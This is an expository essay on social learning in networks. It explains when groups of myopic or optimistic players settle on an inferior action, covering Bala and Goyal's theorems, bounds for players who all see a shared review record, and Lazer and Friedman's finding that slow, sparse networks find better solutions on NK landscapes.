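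A society avoids settling on the wrong action if its players' starting beliefs vary widely enough. For every possible state and every degree of confidence short of certainty, some player must start out at least that confident that the state is the true one. A player who starts out 99% confident in the new action gives it up only at a tally of minus twelve, and the chance that the tally she sees ever falls that low is at most (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. This holds with or without a Royal Family, because each trial she sees has a 60% chance of success, whoever makes it. A player who starts out 99.9% confident has at most a 0.07% chance of giving up. If the society has players arbitrarily close to certain, its risk of failure is smaller than any positive number, and so is zero.

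The condition must cover every state because nobody knows in advance which one is true. Bala and Goyal admit that the condition is strong, since nearly all of the society's learning depends on a single player who happens to be almost certain of the truth.

Even if everyone starts out highly confident that the new action is good, the society can settle on the wrong action when no one's confidence exceeds a fixed limit short of certainty. Bala and Goyal show this with an action whose results are losses of varying size. Suppose that the new action loses 1 on average if it is good and 2 if it is bad, that the losses follow an exponential distribution, and that the safe action always loses 1.5. The best possible result, a loss of almost nothing, only doubles a player's odds that the new action is good, while a loss of 10 divides them by 74. If everyone is at most 99% confident, a single royal's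 loss of 15 in the first round makes the whole society abandon the new action, even players with perfect local luck. Such a loss is very unlikely, but its probability is the same for any number of players.

The other condition reverses this asymmetry. Bala and Goyal say that an action generates unbounded positive information if its results can favour the true state over every false one by any factor, however large. An action with normally distributed payoffs meets this condition, but the one in the main example does not, because a success multiplies a player's odds by only 1.5.

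Suppose the new action's profit has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1 if the action is good and 0 if it is bad. The safe action pays 0.5. A profit of y from the new action then multiplies the odds that it is good by e^(y − 0.5). If the royals' bad results divide everyone's odds by 1,000, a player needs a profit of about 7.4 to cancel them. Fewer than one trial in ten billion earns that much, but with infinitely many players trying the action, some will earn it.

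This is the idea behind Bala and Goyal's Proposition 4.1, which requires infinitely many players who initially favour the best action, have at most K neighbours each, and have neighbourhoods that overlap only in the Royal Family. The proof starts by supposing that the society can settle on the wrong action. The family's misleading evidence always has some finite limit. Whatever that limit is, each of these players has a positive chance of getting an early result good enough to outweigh it and then having no serious bad luck. Given the family's results, these players' chances are independent, so at least one of them succeeds and stays with the best action, which contradicts the supposition.

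A similar result holds for people who decide one after another and see some earlier choices but no payoffs. In a 2008 working paper, Acemoglu and his co-authors proved that these people eventually choose correctly if private hints can be arbitrarily strong and each person almost always sees a recent choice. If the hints have limited strength, learning fails in most networks but succeeds in some random ones. In both models, one person's private evidence can be strong enough to outweigh the evidence that everyone shares.

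### Players who start out on the wrong action

Theorem 4.1 and Proposition 4.1 rely on players who favour the best action from the first round. Theorem 4.2 shows that players who begin with a worse action can also lead a society to the best one.

Suppose that each of several crops succeeds 45%, 55% or 60% of the time, and that trying one gives no information about the others. Crop A succeeds 60% of the time and crop B 55%. A farmer is 70% confident that A succeeds 60% of the time, so she expects it to have a success rate of at least 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.555. She expects B to do even better, so she plants it first. As the harvests accumulate, her estimate for B approaches its true value of 0.55. Her estimate for A stays at 0.555 or higher because she has no new evidence about it, so she eventually switches to A.

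This is certain only if she is more than two-thirds confident that A is a 60% crop. If she is less confident, she might expect 0.54 from A and stay with B forever, since B never turns out to be worse than 0.55.

Once she tries A, there is a positive chance that her neighbourhood's first results are good and that later bad luck never outweighs them. Taking this chance as λ gives the same bound, (1 − λ)ᵐ, where m is the number of locally independent players who are confident enough in A. Infinitely many such players guarantee complete learning.

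The theorem also covers actions that carry information about one another. In this case, Bala and Goyal assume that every action except the safe one can distinguish between all the states, given enough trials, so a player who begins on an inferior action also learns about the best one. She only needs enough initial confidence in the true state to expect more from the best action than from the safe one. Each informative action must also be able to produce results that favour the true state without making the best action look worse.

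Theorem 4.2 is no remedy for a Royal Family, because it still requires locally independent players.

### A few samples that weigh on everyone

The Royal Family adds links to the line, but the number of links does not cause the failure. With a family of five, a player outside it watches seven others, which is about 7% of the others in a society of 100 and 0% on an infinite line. If the infinite line has no family and each player watches four neighbours on either side, she watches eight others, yet Theorem 4.1 guarantees complete learning because there are infinitely many neighbourhoods that do not overlap.

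Bala and Goyal also describe a society in which only half of the line, the players from 0 upwards, watches the royal family. Players below 0 see only their immediate neighbours. The family still has an infinite audience, but complete learning returns. If the royals all fail with the new action, the players who watch them stop using it, but somebody below 0 always continues. Player 0 watches player −1, whose good results can bring her back to the new action, and it then spreads to the players above her.

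A society can settle on the wrong action when a few results reach everyone and outweigh what each player learns locally. Looking back on this research, Goyal drew the same lesson from two later models. Golub and Jackson studied people who form opinions by averaging those of their neighbours, and showed that a large society learns the truth if and only if each person's influence on the final opinion becomes negligible as the society grows. In the sequential model of Acemoglu and his co-authors, society learns the truth only if people do not keep watching the same few early deciders.

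Simulations that hold density fixed offer some evidence that centralised networks settle on the wrong action more often. *Network Structure and Collective Intelligence in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2020) simulates networks of 1,000 players with an average of 20 links each, a density of 0.02. The more the links were concentrated on a few central players, the less often the population chose the best option, and in the most centralised networks it did so in only about 15% of runs. These players were trying to coordinate with their neighbours, not to discover unknown payoffs, so the comparison with Bala and Goyal is loose. *Learning in Networks*, by Choi, Goyal and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people could see their neighbours' guesses, and there too a Royal Family network was more likely than others to sustain an incorrect consensus.

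A few results shift beliefs less if each one is less informative. Koh and Li (2025) studied this in *Balanced Social Learning*, in a setting where everybody sees every past result. Myopic people arrive one at a time and choose between two products, each of high or low quality. They differ in which they would prefer if both were equally good. Society loses out if people stop choosing a good product that some of them would have liked best.

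For any fixed kind of review, this happens with positive probability. The probability can approach zero if each review moves opinion only slightly, because people with different tastes then keep buying both products. Opinion of a good product must also rise steadily, with little random movement around the trend. An example is a review system in which a bad product occasionally gets a review that proves it is bad, and a good product never gets a bad review. As these conclusive reviews become rarer, the probability falls at least exponentially fast, provided that starting opinions and tastes are balanced enough for both products to remain in use.

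### What the conditions leave open

Bala and Goyal's conditions guarantee learning, but a society that violates them may still learn. Suppose 1,001 players, all 65% confident in the new action, form a star, in which one central player watches the other 1,000 and each of them watches only her. Everyone sees the centre, so no two players are locally independent, and Theorem 4.1 shows only that the risk of failure is at most 8/9.

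The true risk is less than one in a billion. The central player sees 1,001 results in the first round, about 60% of them successes, and her tally will almost certainly never fall to minus two. She keeps using the new action, and her results eventually bring back anyone who has stopped. The royals have an equally large audience, but each of them sees at most one player outside the family. Overlapping neighbourhoods prevent the theorem from applying in either case, and no condition in the paper distinguishes the two cases.

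Players who plan ahead can settle on the wrong action even when links run in both directions. Mossel and colleagues constructed such an equilibrium on a network where myopic players learn the right action. In this network, a "king" and a large crowd of ordinary people watch one another. The people ignore their own hints in the first two rounds, because the king would otherwise stop passing on what he learns from his advisers. The crowd's information is lost, so the society depends on a fixed number of advisers, who may all be wrong.

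The theorems also don't show how likely a large but finite society is to settle on the wrong action. Bala and Goyal give failure rates only for the rings and the 100-player families, and their bounds can greatly overstate the risk. The theorems don't settle what happens when only a few players are optimistic, or when some players have very large audiences that don't include the whole society.

Banihashem and colleagues object that Bala and Goyal make such strong assumptions about players' beliefs that greedy players would essentially succeed in Banihashem and colleagues' model too. The objection fits the condition on widely spread beliefs, under which some player is almost certain of the truth. It has less force against the infinite line without a family, where any confidence above 50% is enough. There, success is guaranteed because the line contains infinitely many separate neighbourhoods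 with independent results. In Banihashem and colleagues' model, everyone sees all past results, so there are no separate neighbourhoods and success depends much more on players' initial beliefs.

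## How likely is failure when everyone sees everything?

Bala and Goyal's theorems identify societies in which the risk of learning failure vanishes, but rarely give the size of the risk in other societies. The risk is easier to calculate when every player sees every past result, because all players then share the same evidence. Banihashem and colleagues studied this case in a 2023 paper, motivated by customers who read online reviews.

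### A queue of players

Players arrive one at a time. Each sees the whole public record, takes one of two actions, gets a success or a failure, adds it to the record and leaves for good. The record starts with N₀ results for each action, which represent early reviews by journalists or paid testers. One action's chance of success is higher than the other's by Δ, and the results of one give no information about the other.

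Each player gives both actions a score and takes the action with the higher one. An unbiased player uses the average of the results so far. Other players may depart from the average, within limits:

average − √(η/n) ≤ score ≤ average + √(η/n)

Here n is the number of results for that action, and η sets how far a player's estimate may be from the observed success rate. After 100 results, η = 1 allows a difference of 0.1 in either direction. The true success rate lies within the allowed range with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η), which is 73% for η = 1 and 96% for η = 2.

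An optimist always uses the top of the range and a pessimist the bottom. The range also allows for players who give recent reviews more weight, favor one action, or choose partly at random. Players may behave differently from one another.

### How the group gets stuck

Banihashem and colleagues proved that, for any mixture of such players,

probability that nobody in the queue takes the better action ≥ A × √((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−B(η + N₀Δ²))

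A and B are positive constants that depend only on how close the success rates are to 0 or 1. The formula does not include the number of players, T, so adding players does not make failure less likely. Expected regret is at least this probability times Δ times T, so it grows in proportion to T.

The proof considers the chance that the better action does badly in its early reviews while the worse action's average never falls below some modest level. If that level is far enough above the better action's early average, the worse action always has the higher score, and nobody tries the better one again. These two events concern different actions, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

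Suppose the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, each action starts with ten reviews, and all players are unbiased. The better action has a 5.5% chance of three or fewer successes in its ten reviews, for an average of at most 0.3. The worse action has a 38% chance that its average never falls below one third. To calculate this, count +2 for each success and −1 for each failure, so the average is at least one third whenever the total is at least zero. If r is the chance that the total ever falls one below its current level, then r = 0.5 + 0.5r³. This gives r = 0.618, so the chance that it never does is 0.382. If both events happen, the players ignore the better action forever, so the probability of this failure is at least 0.055 × 0.382, or 2.1%.

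This counts only one way of failing, so the true risk is higher. An older, simpler argument covers only the case where all ten early reviews of the better action are failures, which has a probability of 0.01%.

The same calculation shows the effect of η. If players may move a score by 0.05 after ten reviews, the better action is sure to stay behind only if it has two successes or fewer, and the guaranteed risk drops to 0.5%. If they may move it by 0.1, the guaranteed risk is 0.06%. It falls quickly because a biased player might favour the better action, and only worse results for that action can rule this out.

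The early reviews have the same effect as Bala and Goyal's Royal Family, and an unlucky run of them does as much harm in a queue of a million people as in a queue of a hundred.

A technical condition of the theorem requires more than 400 early reviews of each action when the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5 and η = 1. Banihashem and colleagues also proved a version for shorter records, in which the group may try the better action a limited number of times before giving it up. That version makes the mild assumptions that players treat the actions alike when every result is a failure and that successes never make an action less attractive.

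### Unbiased players and pessimists

For unbiased players η is zero, and the bound becomes A × (1/√N₀) × e^(−BN₀Δ²). The gap Δ matters once N₀ is large compared with 1/Δ², which means well over 100 early reviews for a gap of 0.1 and well over 10,000 for a gap of 0.01. With that many reviews, players can usually identify the better action. With fewer, the bound shrinks only with the square root of N₀, so a hundred times as many reviews reduce it tenfold. A small gap makes failure harder to avoid, but players also lose less expected reward each time they choose the worse action.

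Pessimists do no better than unbiased players. Banihashem and colleagues proved the same bound for them, with no reduction for η, provided that N₀ is large enough relative to the strongest pessimism in the queue. A pessimist deducts a margin that shrinks as reviews accumulate, which favours the action with more reviews. For example, if η = 0.1 and the better action averages 0.5 from ten reviews while the worse one averages 0.45 from 1,000, the pessimist scores them 0.40 and 0.44. She therefore chooses the worse action, even though the better one has the higher average.

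With more than two actions, the risk of failure depends on how many are good. If one action is best and several others are slightly worse, players can get stuck on any of the others, and the bound grows with their number until it reaches one half. If only one action is bad, failure requires unlucky results from all the good ones at once, and the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of good actions.

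Banihashem and colleagues also simulated queues of 1,000 players choosing between two actions. The actions had success rates of 0.55 and 0.45 in one case and 0.51 and 0.49 in the other. The researchers ran each case 1,000 times for every type of player and recorded how often everyone from a given point onward took the worse action. Failures were common, especially among pessimists. Strong optimists failed less often, so the researchers lengthened the queue to 10,000 players to make their failures easier to see.

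Suppose each action starts with one review. Unbiased players are stuck from the start if the better action failed and the worse one succeeded, which has a 20% chance in the first case and a 24% chance in the second.

### Players with prior beliefs

The players so far have relied only on the record, whereas Bala and Goyal's start with a prior. Banihashem and colleagues first considered independent Beta priors, which work like imaginary earlier reviews of each action. A player with such a prior who takes the action with the higher expected success rate stays within the range above, for an η that depends on the strength of the prior and the number of real reviews. The failure bounds therefore apply to her too, even if her prior is unrelated to the true success rates.

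A second result assumes that the priors are right, meaning the true success rates come from the distribution the players believe in. Suppose everyone expects product A to satisfy 60% of buyers and product B 50%. Then the probability that nobody ever tries B is at least 0.6 − 0.5, or 10%.

The expected difference between A's rate and B's, given the record so far, starts at 0.1. Like the gambler's money in a fair game, its average value does not change. If somebody eventually tries B, the difference at that moment is zero or less. If nobody does, it is at most 1. For the average to stay at 0.1, the probability that nobody ever tries B must therefore be at least 0.1.

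Never trying B is a mistake only when B is better. But if beliefs about the two products are independent, whether anyone tries B depends only on A's reviews, so B is as likely to be excellent when everyone ignores it as when someone tries it. Banihashem and colleagues showed that regret then grows in proportion to T, as long as B might be almost perfect and A is not too likely to be. Another version of the result covers beliefs over finitely many states, which Bala and Goyal use.

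### What a few optimists can do

Optimists also fail, but the chance falls exponentially as η rises. Banihashem and colleagues proved that if every player is an optimist,

regret ≤ C × [T × e^(−Dη) × Δ(1 + log(1/Δ)) + η/Δ]

for some constants C and D. The first term is the cost of getting stuck, and the second is the cost of trying the worse action often enough to rule it out. This upper bound and the earlier lower bound both fall exponentially with η, so the lower bound has the right general form.

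An optimist adds a bonus to each action's average, and the bonus is larger for actions with fewer reviews. Suppose η = 1 and the better action has three successes in ten, so its score is 0.3 + 0.316 = 0.616. If the worse action's average stays at 0.5, its score drops below 0.616 after 75 reviews, and the optimists return to the better action. But if the better action began with one success in ten, which happens with probability of about 0.2%, its score is only 0.416, and the group returns to it only if the worse action also does badly. To remove this risk as the queue grows, η must grow with the logarithm of T, and the players then behave like a standard exploring algorithm.

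A similar bound holds when only some newcomers are optimists. If each newcomer is an optimist with probability q, and the others stay within some wider range, the first term of the bound is unchanged and the second becomes the width of that range divided by qΔ. The optimists supply the reviews of the better action, and once there are enough reviews, even a pessimist scores it above the worse action.

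The optimists may take a long time to do this. With a gap of 0.1 and a range of η = 1, the proof requires about 12,800 optimists, or about 256,000 newcomers if one in twenty is an optimist. The proof's constants are generous, so the real wait may be far shorter. With η fixed, a small chance of permanent failure also remains, so a few optimists make the group only about as safe as a queue made up entirely of optimists.

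Bala and Goyal's kind of optimist, who starts out with high confidence in the new action, has a similar effect. If every player in the queue starts out 65% confident, the risk of failure is 44%, the same as for a lone player, however many players arrive. If one newcomer in twenty starts out 90% confident, the risk falls to 9%, as it did for the player with a confident neighbour. The share of confident newcomers affects how long the recovery takes, but not the risk.

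### When exploiting is enough

In the queue, trying one action reveals nothing about the other. When actions do reveal something about each other, myopic players may not need optimists. Slivkins and colleagues found that this depends on whether the problem contains a decoy, and their examples suggest that most problems contain one.

Suppose a gardener chooses whether to use compost and whether to use lime. Each adds its effect to the yield if she uses it and subtracts the same amount if she leaves it out. Compost's true effect is 0.6 and lime's is 0.3, so using both yields 0.9 above normal, and compost alone yields 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If compost's effect were 0.2 and lime's −0.1, compost alone would also yield 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and it would be the best choice. A gardener who comes to believe the second pair of effects keeps using compost alone, and her harvests keep matching what she expects.

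Slivkins and his co-authors proved that almost all problems with additive effects like these have a decoy. Decoys also exist in almost all problems where similar actions have similar payoffs, or where the payoff is a polynomial function of a single number such as a price.

Greedy play does better when circumstances vary from one decision to the next. If payoffs are additive and circumstances are diverse enough, players measure every effect whatever rule they follow, so no decoys remain. Without decoys, any algorithm that drops actions once it knows they are inferior also succeeds.

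These results are more informative about whether a group can fail than about how often it does. The guaranteed minimum chance that a group falls for a decoy shrinks exponentially as the differences between the possible payoffs get smaller, and may be tiny. The 2023 bounds for unrelated actions are much stronger.

### Several decisions each

In 2026 Banihashem and colleagues, now with Natalie Collina as a co-author, studied whether failure disappears when each player makes several choices and can therefore explore for her own benefit. In their model, each player makes m decisions in a row and then leaves. Their examples include people who try several prompts on an AI system and share the results. Each player plans her m decisions optimally, given the record and a prior that everyone shares. She may skip a turn, and each try subtracts a small amount from her payoff.

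They proved that, for any fixed m, the group still gives up on the better action with positive probability, and average regret again grows in proportion to the number of players. This holds whether a player cares about the sum of her results, the best one or the worst one.

A newcomer tries a neglected action only if success with it could change what she does in her remaining decisions. Suppose m = 5, and everyone starts with a weak belief about the second action, equivalent to one success in three tries. After nine failures, the belief is equivalent to one success in twelve. Four successes would raise it to five in sixteen, or 31%, which is below the original one third. If the first action's estimated success rate is still above 31%, no newcomer has a reason to try the second.

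If the second action succeeds 60% of the time, the probability of nine straight failures is 0.026%. The guaranteed risk falls exponentially as m grows, but how fast the actual risk falls is an open question.

There are exceptions when players cannot skip and trying carries no penalty. If a player cares only about her best result and succeeds at once, she has nothing left to gain, so she chooses at random for the rest of her turn. These random choices provide enough exploration for the group to learn.

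### Do Bala and Goyal's beliefs do the work?

The queue is a direct test of the 2023 paper's objection that greedy players in the queue would also essentially succeed if they held the beliefs Bala and Goyal assume.

Any confidence above 50% is enough to prevent failure on the infinite line. In the queue, players fail 44% of the time if they are all 65% confident, and 9% of the time if they are all 90% confident. The risk is never zero at any fixed confidence, because all the players depend on the same run of results.

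The objection does hold under Bala and Goyal's condition on widely spread beliefs. If the queue never runs out of ever more confident newcomers, someone always tries the new action again, and the group eventually learns.

Bala and Goyal's own examples of failure count against the objection, since the society with the Royal Family can abandon the better action even though everyone initially favours it. In a finite society, being confident but not certain makes players less likely to fall for the decoy, but they still can.

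### Players who stay and act at once

Bala and Goyal's players stay in the society and all choose at the same time, which can make failure much less likely when everyone sees everything. Suppose 100 players, all 65% confident in the new action, try it together. They give it up after the first round only if at least 51 of them fail, which has a probability of 1.7%, and later rounds bring the total to less than 2%. If the same 100 players chose one after another, the risk would be up to 44%, because the first two could fail and discourage the rest. With 1,000 players acting at once, the risk is less than one in a billion. The 2023 result that a large population does not protect against failure therefore depends on players arriving one by one.

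A long life does not protect a myopic player, as the case of the lone player shows. Even a player who plans ahead may settle on the worse action when future payoffs are discounted, a 1974 result of Rothschild's that Goyal recalled. The 2026 paper argues that, unlike its own players, long-lived players who plan ahead and watch one another cannot fail, since each could eventually find the best action alone. This seems too strong, because the models it refers to discount future payoffs.

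The lower bounds on failure do not hold for networks in general. They assume that everyone reads the same record, and on the infinite line, where there is no such record, the risk is zero. Little is known about the cases between these extremes. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins call partly observed history an important open question, not understood even when each player makes only one decision. This question covers one-shot players on a network, since each sees only her neighbours' part of the record. Hiding part of the record can sometimes help, as in the network that Nicole Immorlica and her co-authors designed in 2020 to get one-shot players to explore.

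## How does Lazer and Friedman's best-action rule work, and why did the slowest network win?

In Lazer and Friedman's 2007 paper, *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated players also benefited from seeing only part of the record. On complex problems, they ended up with better solutions on a line than on a complete network.

### The rule, step by step

A solution is a row of N digits, each 0 or 1, and every possible row has a fixed score. The players start with random solutions. In each round, every player goes through the same steps:

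1. It looks at the solutions and scores of its neighbours.
2. If any neighbour has a higher score than its own, it copies the best neighbour's whole solution, and its turn ends.
3. If no neighbour does better, it flips one of its own digits, picked at random, and checks the new score. It keeps the change if the score is higher and otherwise goes back.

A player has no record of the solutions it has dropped or the flips that failed, so it may test the same flip repeatedly. It never has to give up payoff to learn, because a failed flip leaves its payoff unchanged. But it searches only in rounds when it has nobody to copy, and it tries changing only one digit.

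Joshua Becker published a version of the model, *Problem Solving in Networks*, on Modeling Commons in 2017. His program stops when all players hold the same solution, which is bound to happen on a connected network. A player's score never falls under the rule, and there are finitely many solutions, so every score eventually stops changing. If two neighbours then had different scores, the lower-scoring one would copy the other and its score would rise, so all players must end up with the same score, as in Bala and Goyal's equal-payoff theorem. Since two different solutions almost never have the same score, the players also end up with the same solution. The network affects which solution that is and how long the group takes to reach it.

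### March's slow learners

Lazer and Friedman took their question from James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). March argued that exploitation brings more certain and earlier returns than exploration, so organisations that learn from experience drift towards it. He thought this made learning "effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run".

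He illustrated the point with a simulated organisation of 50 people. Reality consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. On each fact, a person has a right belief, a wrong belief or no belief. The organisation also has an official set of beliefs, which March called its code. The code starts out blank. Nobody observes reality directly. In each period, a person who disagrees with the code on some fact adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability, the socialisation rate. The code moves towards the majority view of the people who are right about more facts than it is.

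People and the code eventually hold the same beliefs, including some that are wrong. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and found that the final beliefs were more accurate when people learned from the code slowly. A dissenting belief has a 73% chance of surviving three periods of disagreement with the code at a socialisation rate of 0.1, but only a 0.1% chance at a rate of 0.9. The code can improve only by learning from people who differ from it, so an organisation that quickly makes everyone agree loses its source of corrections.

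A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform population with the same average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners knew more along the way. March noted that nobody has an obvious reason to volunteer as a slow learner, and bandit players are reluctant to explore for others for the same reason.

Players in Lazer and Friedman's model copy one another directly, not through a shared code as in March's model. A long chain of links slows the copying, much as a low socialisation rate does in March's organisation. Lazer and Friedman's players can also discover new solutions by flipping digits, whereas March's people could only recombine what somebody already believed.

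### How an NK landscape scores a solution

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised NK landscapes in the 1980s to study how evolution works when the effect of one gene depends on others. In *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017), Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues describe how NK landscapes later spread to computing, economics and management science. In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997), Daniel Levinthal used one to model firms whose attributes interact, and found that a firm's form at its founding has a lasting effect on its later form.

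Each of the N components has its own table of values. The entry that applies depends on the component's own digit and the digits of K other components. The solution's score is the average of the N entries that apply. The entries are normally random, but the example below uses hand-picked ones, with N = 3 and K = 1. Component 1 depends on component 2, component 2 on component 3, and component 3 on component 1.

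| Own digit, other digit | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

To score 110, take each component in turn. Component 1 is 1 and so is component 2, which gives 11. Component 2 is 1 and component 3 is 0, which gives 2. Component 3 is 0 and component 1 is 1, which gives 2. The average is 15/3, or 5. The same calculation gives the other seven scores:

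| Solution | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

A local peak is a solution that no single flip improves. This landscape has two, 000 and 111. To get from 000 to 111, a player would have to drop to a score of 3, then climb to 4 or 5, and then to 10. The rule never allows the first flip because it lowers the score. The three components depend on one another, so a flip that lowers the score by itself would raise it if made together with the other two.

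K sets how common such traps are. *NK Fitness Landscapes* (Altenberg, 1997) describes the two extremes. If K is 0, each digit can be set correctly independently of the others, so there is a single peak and a player can climb to it from anywhere. If K is N − 1, every flip redraws all the values, so neighbouring solutions have unrelated scores and one solution in N + 1 is a local peak. With 20 components, that makes nearly 50,000 peaks among 1,048,576 solutions, and a typical climb ends after about three steps.

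### Three players and two peaks

Suppose that player A starts at 000, B at 100 and C at 110 on the small landscape above.

On a complete network, B and C both see A's score of 6 and copy its solution, 000, in the first round. A has nobody better to copy, so it flips a digit, gets 3 and goes back to 000. All three now hold 000, and because every flip gives 3, they never leave it. C had been one flip away from the best solution, but gave up its position because A's score was higher at the time.

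If the players stand in a line in the order A, B, C, then C sees only B. B scores 3, so C has nobody to copy and flips one of its own digits. With probability 1/3 it picks the last digit and reaches 111, which B copies in the second round and A in the third. If C picks one of the other two digits, it stays at 110. B copied 000 from A in the first round, so C sees that 000 scores 6 and copies it in the second, and all three players are stuck at 000. The line therefore reaches the best solution one time in three, while the complete network never reaches it.

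A second player at 100 between B and C gives C more time. In the first round B copies 000, the new player copies 110 from C, and C makes its first try. If that fails, C still sees only a score of 5 beside it in the second round, which is no better than its own, so it tries again. 000 reaches C's neighbourhood only in the third round. C therefore gets two tries, and the group's chance of finding 111 is 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9. With a third player at 100 in the middle, the chance rises to 72%, partly because the players between A and C now sometimes make tries of their own.

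The four-player case also shows what the delay costs. The table gives the average score per player that one would expect at each stage.

| Four players | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 4.25 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Line | 4.25 | 5.92 | 6.78 | 8.22 |

After one round, the line is slightly behind the complete network because one player has copied a score of 5 instead of the 6 it would have copied there. After two rounds, the line is ahead.

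Even here, a line doesn't guarantee success. If C stands next to A, it copies 000 at once and the three-player line gets stuck, just as the complete network does. The line is also less likely to succeed in Becker's program, where the players act one after another in random order and each sees what the others have just done. C then gets its try only if its turn comes before B's, which halves the line's chance to 1/6.

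### A landscape with a million solutions

Lazer and Friedman's main simulations had 100 players, 20 components and K = 5, so each component's table has 64 entries, one for each combination of six digits. Even if every player tested a different solution in each of 100 rounds, the group would see less than 1% of the landscape.

A flip changes six of the 20 entries on average, the component's own and those of the five others that on average depend on it, and leaves the other 14 alone. Neighbouring solutions therefore have similar scores. The correlation between the scores of two solutions that differ in d digits, from a formula Altenberg gives for components that depend on randomly chosen others, is

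(1 − d/N) × (1 − K/(N − 1))ᵈ

For N = 20 and K = 5, the correlation between two solutions' scores is 0.70 when they differ in one digit, 0.16 when they differ in five and 0.02 when they differ in ten. Two random solutions differ in ten digits on average, so their scores are practically unrelated. A player can improve through small changes, but can learn almost nothing from a good solution's score about solutions that differ from it in many digits.

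However, in *Local Optima Networks*, Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014) describe how the local peaks of NK landscapes tend to cluster in a "central massif", and how higher peaks tend to have wider basins, meaning that more starting points lead uphill to them. Separate climbs from different starting points therefore have a fair chance of reaching a high peak.

Lazer and Friedman divided each score by the highest score on its landscape and raised the result to the eighth power. A solution at 95% of the best score counts for 0.66, one at 90% for 0.43 and one at 80% for 0.17. They rescaled the scores because a raw score is an average of 20 random numbers, which is usually near the middle, so raw scores bunch together and an ordinary solution looks almost as good as an excellent one.

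Raising scores to the eighth power keeps solutions in the same order, so it changes no player's choice, but it magnifies the differences between groups. Altenberg reports an approximation meant for large K. With K = 5 and table entries between 0 and 1, it gives the typical local peak a raw score of about 0.72, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A group that could keep the best of five independent peaks would score about 5% higher than a group that found one. After the eighth power, the gain would be about 40%.

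### The line against the complete network

Lazer and Friedman ran their two extreme networks, the complete network and the line, on 1,000 landscapes. On the complete network, scores rose steeply at first and then levelled off. On the line, they rose slowly but kept rising, and the two curves crossed near round 18. In the long run, the line scored higher on 845 landscapes and the complete network on 26, and they tied on the other 129. The eighth power affects the height of the curves but not this count, because each group ends up on a single solution and rescaling two scores doesn't change which is higher.

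The complete network starts fast because everyone can adopt the best of 100 random solutions in the first round. If the table entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, that solution's raw score averages about 0.66. In the line, a player who isn't at either end can adopt only the best of three solutions, which averages about 0.55.

From then on, the 100 players on the complete network act almost as a single searcher. They all hold the same solution, which has only 20 possible flips, so about five players test each flip. In the next round, the rest copy whoever found the largest improvement, and the group climbs one hill. It is on that hill because one starting solution scored highest, but the best starting solution may not lead to the highest peak.

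On the line, a player who is not at either end has a better score than both neighbours one time in three. About 34 of the 100 players therefore search on their own in the first round, each from a different solution, compared with one player on the complete network. A solution spreads by at most one player in each direction per round, so by round 18, when the curves cross, the best starting solution can have reached no more than 37 players. Elsewhere on the line, other groups are still improving different solutions. When two groups meet, each has improved its solution over many rounds, and the better one spreads along the line.

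As a rough illustration, suppose that a single climb has a 10% chance of reaching the highest peak. The chance that at least one of five independent climbs reaches it is then 41%. The climbs on a line are not fully independent, since neighbours copy one another from the start, and some end early when a better starting solution displaces them, as C's did in the three-player example. But a line still has several climbs under way at once, while the complete network has one.

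*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2005), an earlier version of the work, compared the efficient network to the hare and the poorly connected one to the tortoise. Biologists had already found a similar effect. Altenberg describes a 1995 simulation by Aviv Bergman and colleagues in which organisms lived along a row and mated and dispersed over shorter or longer distances. The more rugged the landscape, the more the population gained from being split into local groups. Sewall Wright had proposed in the 1930s that small, partly separate populations could help a species escape from a local peak.

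### Density, shortcuts and hubs

A line and a complete network differ in both number of links and path length. The line has 99 links, and its shortest paths average about 34 links, while the longest is 99. The complete network has 4,950 links, and every shortest path has length 1.

Lazer and Friedman therefore also compared random networks of different densities. Denser networks did better early and worse late, in line with the results for the two extremes. But a random network can be efficient with few links. With 100 players and ten links each, a density of about 0.1, the average shortest path is only about two links. Adding a few links to a sparse network removes most of its slowness, and adding the rest to make it complete shortens the paths comparatively little.

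Small-world networks separate path length from density more cleanly. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced them in 1998 to describe social networks in which most ties are local but a few reach far away. Lazer and Friedman started with a network in which players see only those near them and moved some of the links to random places. The number of links stayed the same, but each shortcut could join two distant parts of the network. The players improved faster at first but ended up with worse solutions, as if they had been given more links.

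The hub network, a star with one player at its centre, has exactly as many links as the line, but no two players are more than two steps apart. In the first round, about half of the outer players have a better score than the hub and search on their own, while the hub copies the best solution in the group. In the second round, nearly everyone copies that solution from the hub. The group loses its variety only one round later than a complete network would, so it behaves much like one. Bala and Goyal's players, by contrast, were almost certain to learn on a large star.

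### Looking less often and copying badly

If quick copying harms the group, slowing it down without changing the network should also help. Lazer and Friedman tested this by varying how often players looked at their neighbours. Between looks, each player kept flipping digits alone. As with slower networks, looking less often hurt the group early and helped it later.

The three players at 000, 100 and 110 show why even a complete network benefits. If they look at one another immediately, they get stuck at 000. If each first spends some rounds searching alone, their chance of finding 111 rises quickly:

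| Rounds alone before the first look | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group finds 111 | 0% | 33% | 65% | 81% |

After one round of searching alone, only C can have reached 111. After two, B may have reached it too, through 110 or 101. If all the players search alone until no flip helps and only then compare, the group is certain to find 111, because C's search can only end there. In this example, players who search alone score only slightly less after the first round, averaging 5.9 against 6 for players who copy at once.

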